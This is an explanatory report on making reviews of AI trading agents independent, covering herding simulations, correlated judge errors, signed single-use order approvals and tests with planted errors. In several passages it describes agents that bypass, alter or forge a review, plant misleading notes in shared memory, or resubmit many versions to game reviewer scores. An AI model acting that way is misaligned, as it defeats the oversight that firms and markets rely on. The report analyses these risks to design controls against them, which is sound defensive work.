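Agents that think alike can also make market prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a stock whose true value started at $100, rose to $120 and then fell to $90. They gradually replaced random traders with agents that all ran on the same model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a Gemini Flash model. When the signal of the stock's value was reasonably accurate, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of agents grew. In markets made up entirely of agents, the average gap between the price and the true value was between $1.30 and $2.10, depending on the model.

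Then every agent received commentary that falsely described the signal as 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only agents, the average gap rose to between five and seven times its level in markets with only random traders. The share of agents' orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% under neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

This was an extreme test, because all eight comments in every round agreed and told the agents to trade on the lower value. Each simulated market used only one model, so the claim that mixing models wouldn't help comes from the equation rather than the experiment. Wang and Saxena's runs with mixed models provide more direct evidence for it.

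Ross and colleagues also conclude that more capable models pose a greater risk because they trade more alike. The evidence for this is weaker, since they compared 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, and some of the similarity could be a sensible response to the same price trends.

### The Bank of England on market-wide stops

In her June speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that agents could amplify volatility if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". Trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she said the risk could grow quickly. She also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic".

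Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but did not propose one. The Bank is working with the BIS Innovation Hub and Germany's Bundesbank on experimental simulations to learn which features of agents lead to herding.

CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes the speech as a possible shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Members of Parliament had criticised the Bank's "wait-and-see approach" in January. Popowicz's (2026) *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* reports that by the end of September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for a kill switch ahead of regulation.

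The simulations show how herding could cause a crash, but not how likely one is, because that depends on how many real accounts hold the same stock and sell everything at once.

Neither study tested human approval. A person who took 20 minutes to approve a sale would be too slow to help an account that needed to sell quickly. But if hundreds of people took different amounts of time, the sales they approved would be spread out, which should make a crash less likely.

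The case for a market-wide stop is mixed. A pause triggered only by one stock's price missed every crash that the false headline caused. Wang and Saxena didn't test a market-wide stop or one that a regulator can order. A regulator would also have only a few minutes to notice the problem.

The controls inside each trading system worked better, but a single firm can't protect the market by adopting them. When corroboration failed for a random quarter of the 800 agents, or about 200 accounts, the headline still crashed the market in at least 80% of runs. This gives regulators or brokers a reason to require such controls rather than leave them to each account's owner.

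## Ways to make the reviewers independent

A firm can make its reviewer less likely to repeat the proposing agent's mistakes by making the two differ in one or more of five ways.

| Difference | Errors it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Mistakes particular to one model | A second supplier, and possibly a weaker reviewer |
| Other data | False or missing information | Extra feeds, and delay while sources disagree |
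| Another method, such as code or a statistical model | Mistakes common to language models | Development work, and no help with open-ended questions |
| Another view of the case | Deference to the proposing agent's argument | More calls to the model for each proposal |
| Separate authority | Agents that bypass, alter or forge a review | Keys and permissions to manage |

### Programs that failed together

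Long before language models, software engineers tried to get independence by giving the same job to different people. In multi-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, every version runs on the same input, and a vote decides the output. The method can be as reliable as its designers hope only if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They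 then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of an extra version they trusted.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If programs with those failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test in about 126 of the million tests. This actually happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight programs failed.

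The common failures involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can also form a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain these mistakes. Some parts of the problem may have been harder for everyone.

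The experiment covered one small program, written mostly by students with little work experience, and the researchers warned that the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it.

The original paper suggests looking for ways that versions fail together and changing the design to prevent them, as hardware engineers do, instead of hoping that separate work will produce different mistakes. The same advice makes sense for trading agents.

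### How much another supplier's model buys

Replacing the reviewer's model is easy, since it may only require changing a setting and paying a second supplier. But recent work on panels of model judges suggests that leading models often make the same mistakes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* had models choose the better of two answers to a prompt. On 400 pairs of answers, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time will both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were unrelated.

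In Kohli's panel of nine models, each of the three most similar pairs joined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest, with a correlation of 0.60. A unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than it looks, because when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

The table shows how changing supplier could affect a trade reviewer. It puts the measured correlations into the formula from the earlier case, in which 10% of proposals are flawed and the reviewer is wrong 20% of the time.

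| Comparison | Correlation, related models | Correlation, different models | Implied change in catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: same developer or different developers | 0.436 | 0.389 | 28% to 33% |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*: three Gemini models, or leading models from different suppliers | 0.40 | 0.42 | 32% to 30% |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*: one small model trained twice, or different small models | 0.36–0.39 | 0.24 | About 35% to 51% |

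These estimates are rough because the correlations come from test questions, not trades. An exact copy of a model is probably more similar to the original than a sibling from the same developer is, so replacing an exact copy might help more than the first two rows suggest.

A weaker model can be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open models, but the small models were wrong on about a third of the pairs. A trade reviewer with that correlation and error rate would catch about 56% of flawed proposals and reject about a third of the sound ones. Small models may be more useful as extra voters. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, although GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% without them.

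In Song's review experiment, two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 shared 52% of the errors that either one found, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. So changing the model affected which errors the reviewers found. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, did no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

Replacing the reviewer with an equally good model from another supplier might raise the catch rate by between 0 and about 15 percentage points. The low end seems more likely when both models are among the strongest available, which fits the earlier findings by Kim, Goel and their colleagues that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A second supplier is still worth trying, but a firm should choose the reviewer by its measured results and not count a different brand as a safeguard.

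### What a second source adds

To catch a false article, the reviewer needs information that didn't come through the proposing agent, such as the company's own announcements or a report from another publisher.

The value of a second news report depends on whether its publisher did any reporting. Suppose a quarter of takeover rumours from a single source lead to a bid, and a second outlet reports 80% of the real bids within an hour. If it does its own reporting and repeats only 5% of the false rumours, its report raises the chance of a bid to

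(0.25 × 0.80) ÷ (0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.05) = 84%.

If the site often copies other sites and repeats 60% of the false rumours, the same calculation gives 31%, hardly more than the starting 25%.

A firm should record where each outlet got its story, and count two articles based on the same anonymous source as one source. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, crashes returned when the second-source check failed for many agents.

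The main cost is delay, because the share price may rise while the system waits.

### Using a method that isn't a language model

Code can check limits and arithmetic without making the same mistakes as a language model, as the audit of investment recommendations showed. A statistical model can also use past cases, rather than the proposal's argument, to estimate how often something happens.

In the example trade, suppose again that the article lifted the shares from $36 to $40. Buying at $40 loses $4 a share if a denial sends them back to $36, and gains $6 if a confirmed bid lifts them to $46. With a probability p of a bid, the trade breaks even when

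6p = 4(1 − p), so p = 40%.

If only 25% of similar rumours have led to bids, the expected result is a loss of $1.50 a share, or $41,250 on 27,500 shares. A persuasive proposal doesn't change this figure. The estimate can still be wrong if the firm has few comparable rumours on record or if this one is better sourced than most.

A reviewer that appears to use a different method can still make the same mistakes. A decision model takes a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, and were significantly more accurate in only a minority of the comparisons.

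The researchers then took 84 of each decision model's most confident errors on graded scales and checked whether the three language models gave the same wrong answers.

| Decision model | Language models' verdicts that repeated the error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because on the scales that several people had rated, the raters had disagreed with each other about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Perplexity built the Decider by further training a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, so it is more like a language model than its output suggests. Jev's developer hasn't disclosed its training data.

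Developers can let a decision model handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a language model. With the inexpensive language models, this raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers picked the confidence cut-off after seeing the answers. This could make review much cheaper for a trading firm, but it would do little about errors that both models make.

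### Judging the case before reading the argument

A reviewer that reads the proposal first may look for reasons to agree with it. To avoid this, the program can run the review in two stages:

1. The reviewer receives the company's name, the account record, prices and news, but no proposal. It records what it would do and the largest position it would accept.
2. The reviewer receives the order and the proposing agent's reasons. It gives a final verdict and names any verified fact that changed its mind.

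If the verdict changes from refusal to approval without a new fact, the program sends the case to a person. The second stage is necessary because the reviewer can't check a claim it hasn't read, and the proposing agent may have found something important.

No study seems to have tested this procedure on trades. The closest result is from the ReguSim study, in which Claude Fable approved more rule-breaking orders after reading the trader's reasons. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a related effect in reviews of code and documents, where a second review in the same session had an F1 score of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a review in a fresh session. A single review in the original session did about as well as the fresh one, so seeing the earlier verdict may do more harm than seeing the conversation that produced the work.

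Hiding the original request from the reviewer had smaller effects. In Song's later experiment, it raised F1 by 2 to 3 points for two Gemini models and barely changed it for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant.

Hiding the proposal from reviewers can reduce their deference to it, but doesn't address errors they have in common. The judges in Kohli's panel never saw one another's answers but still made many of the same errors. When Kohli asked them to reason step by step before answering, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

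### An approval that covers only one order

Separate authority makes the reviewer's verdict binding, while the other differences help the reviewer reach a better one. The reviewer needs its own credentials, memory and instructions, and the proposing agent must not be able to change any of them. If the two share a memory, the proposing agent could store a note that a certain news site is always reliable, and the reviewer would later read it as fact. AllPath applies the same principle when it blocks revisions that would change an agent's authorization level.

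The execution component also needs a way to confirm that the order it is about to send is the one the reviewer approved. The approval should contain the order's exact terms, because if it only reads "approved", an agent could change the order afterwards without detection.

| Part of the approval | In the example trade | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Buy 27,500 shares at no more than $40, with a stop-loss at $38 | Changing the size, price or stop-loss after review |
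| Account and proposal number | The example account, proposal 118 | Using the approval for a different trade |
| Expiry time | 10:20 | Trading on an old decision |
| Single use | Void after one order | Sending the order twice |
| Digital signature | Made with the review program's secret key | Forging an approval |

After the reviewer approves, an ordinary program calculates a hash of these terms, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit. It signs the hash with a key that neither language model can read. The execution component then takes these steps:

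1. Calculate the hash again from the order it is about to send.
2. Check that the signature matches that hash.
3. Check that the approval hasn't expired and that nobody has used or cancelled it.
4. Run the coded limits on current account data.
5. Mark the approval as used and send the order.

If the proposing agent raises the price limit from $40 to $42, the hash no longer matches, so the execution component rejects the order and the agent has to submit a new proposal. If the connection fails after the last step, the component should check with the broker whether the order arrived instead of sending it again.

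Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker may control everything an agent writes. A secure system should still keep that agent within its permissions. They found that three popular tools for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, don't enforce this by default. They ran an attack scenario only on LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three is presented as a permission system, so a developer has to add one.

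Their own permission program gives each agent a short-lived credential that works only for that agent and its task. When one agent passes work to another, the new credential can have narrower permissions but never wider ones. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one broad credential. The program also rejected all 200,000 forged credentials, and each check took about 2.6 microseconds. A stolen credential still worked if the attacker could also imitate the agent's identity, so identity checks need protection too.

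Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they designed the attacks on their own program. The results show that the mechanism can work, but an outside team might find weaknesses that they missed.

Rhodes and Kang, whose company developed the execution records described earlier, add an expiry time for permissions and a way to cancel them. Their system checks for expiry and cancellation when a task starts and again at each action that has an effect. The published rule checks only whether the agent may perform a type of action, such as placing an order, so a trading firm would have to narrow the permission to one exact order. Orders that reach the broker by another route won't appear in the records, which is another reason to keep the brokerage credentials in the execution component alone. In a small prototype, the whole process added about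 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task.

The delay is tiny for most trading, but the firm has to protect and replace its keys. Expired orders also need a new review, which could be inconvenient in a fast market. Separate authority doesn't correct the reviewer's mistakes, so if the reviewer accepts the false takeover report, its approval will still carry a valid signature.

### Testing a reviewer with known errors

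*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that a firm can't find its reviewers' shared mistakes just by counting how often they disagree. Suppose three reviewers each give a proposal 8 out of 10. The proposal may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all three may have overrated it by 5 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so the firm needs outside information to tell them apart.

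Proposals with known answers provide that information. To compare a reviewer on the proposing agent's model with one on a different model, a firm could

1. collect proposals that passed the coded checks, along with the data available at the time,
2. plant a known error in some of them, and include flawed proposals that the agent wrote by itself,
3. have people identify the flaws from the documents,
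4. give both reviewers the same proposals, data and instructions in fresh sessions, with code blocking every test order.

For the takeover trade, one planted error might change "considering a bid" to "about to bid", and another might leave out the existing 22,500 shares. The firm shouldn't ask a stronger language model to decide which proposals are flawed, because Afrin and Shihab show that mistakes in the answer key look exactly like mistakes shared by all the reviewers.

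The number of proposals depends on the difference the firm wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, each reviewer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196 flawed proposals.

The test needs about 400 flawed proposals if the reviewers judge separate sets, but at most about 200 if they judge the same ones and their misses are unrelated or overlap. Detecting a difference between false rejection rates of 4% and 10% takes about 280 sound proposals per reviewer. If both reviewers judge the same 200 flawed and 280 sound proposals, and people need ten minutes to check each one, labelling all 480 will take 80 hours.

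The results might look like this:

| Result | Same model | Different model | Both, if either can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proposals caught | 160 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 185 of 200 |
| Flawed proposals missed | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Sound proposals refused | 11 of 280 | 14 of 280 | 21 of 280 |

Here the different-model reviewer is clearly better. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, both would miss only 200 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 4 flawed proposals, but they both miss 15. Adding the same-model reviewer to the different-model reviewer therefore catches only five more flawed proposals and refuses seven more sound ones.

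The new reviewer may have done better because it was stronger, not because it was different, but the firm can choose it without knowing which. The firm should repeat the test whenever a supplier updates a model, and the reviewers shouldn't keep the test cases in memory.

Giving each proposal only one attempt may make a reviewer look better than it is in practice. In live trading, the proposing agent might write many versions and submit the one that the reviewers score highest. Afrin and Shihab show that, apart from any constant bias, the winning version's score can exceed its true quality by an average of up to

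√(2v × ln K),

where K is the number of versions and v measures the spread of the errors left after averaging the reviewers' scores. If v is 1, the limit is 2.1 points for 10 versions and 3.0 for 100. The program should therefore cap the number of times an agent can resubmit a trade, and hide the reviewers' scores from it.

### The takeover trade under a combined design

Suppose the example account uses all five differences. Its proposing agent and reviewer run on models from different suppliers, and the firm has tested the reviewer on known errors. The false article appears at 10:00.

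| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:06 | The proposing agent submits an order for 30,000 shares at $40, citing the article |
| 10:07 | Before seeing the order, the reviewer notes that the shares have risen from $36 with no company announcement, and would not buy more |
| 10:08 | The reviewer reads the order and the article, finds one anonymous source, and asks for confirmation |
| 10:08 | Code cuts the order to 27,500 shares and calculates that the trade needs a 40% chance of a bid, compared with 25% for similar rumours |
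| 10:15 | Another site repeats the story but credits the first, so the program still counts one source |
| 10:20 | The proposal expires without a signed approval |

The proposing agent may still treat the bid as real, but it can't send the order without approval. If the company denies the report overnight and the shares open at $36, the account avoids a $110,000 loss on the additional shares it didn't buy.

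Now suppose the report was true and the company confirms the bid at 10:25. The shares rise to $44, and the agent submits a new proposal at that price. The existing holding is now worth $990,000 and the account's equity has grown to $10,090,000, so the 20% issuer limit allows

(20% × $10,090,000 − $990,000) ÷ $44 = 23,363 shares.

At $44, the trade gains $2 a share if the price reaches $46 and loses $8 a share if the deal collapses and the price falls back to $36. The deal now needs more than an 80% chance of succeeding for the trade to make money on average. If confirmed bids succeed more often than that, the reviewer can give a five-minute approval to buy 23,363 shares at up to $44. If the agent then raises the limit to $45, it needs another approval.

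If the rumour is true, buying 27,500 shares at $40 gains $165,000 by the time they reach $46, while the later purchase gains about $47,000. Waiting therefore gives up roughly $118,000 in that case, but it avoids a $110,000 loss when the rumour is false. If only a quarter of such rumours are true, waiting saves an average of $82,500 per trade and costs about $29,600. The two amounts are equal when about 48% of the rumours are true, so buying immediately would be more profitable on average only if the firm's sources were much better.
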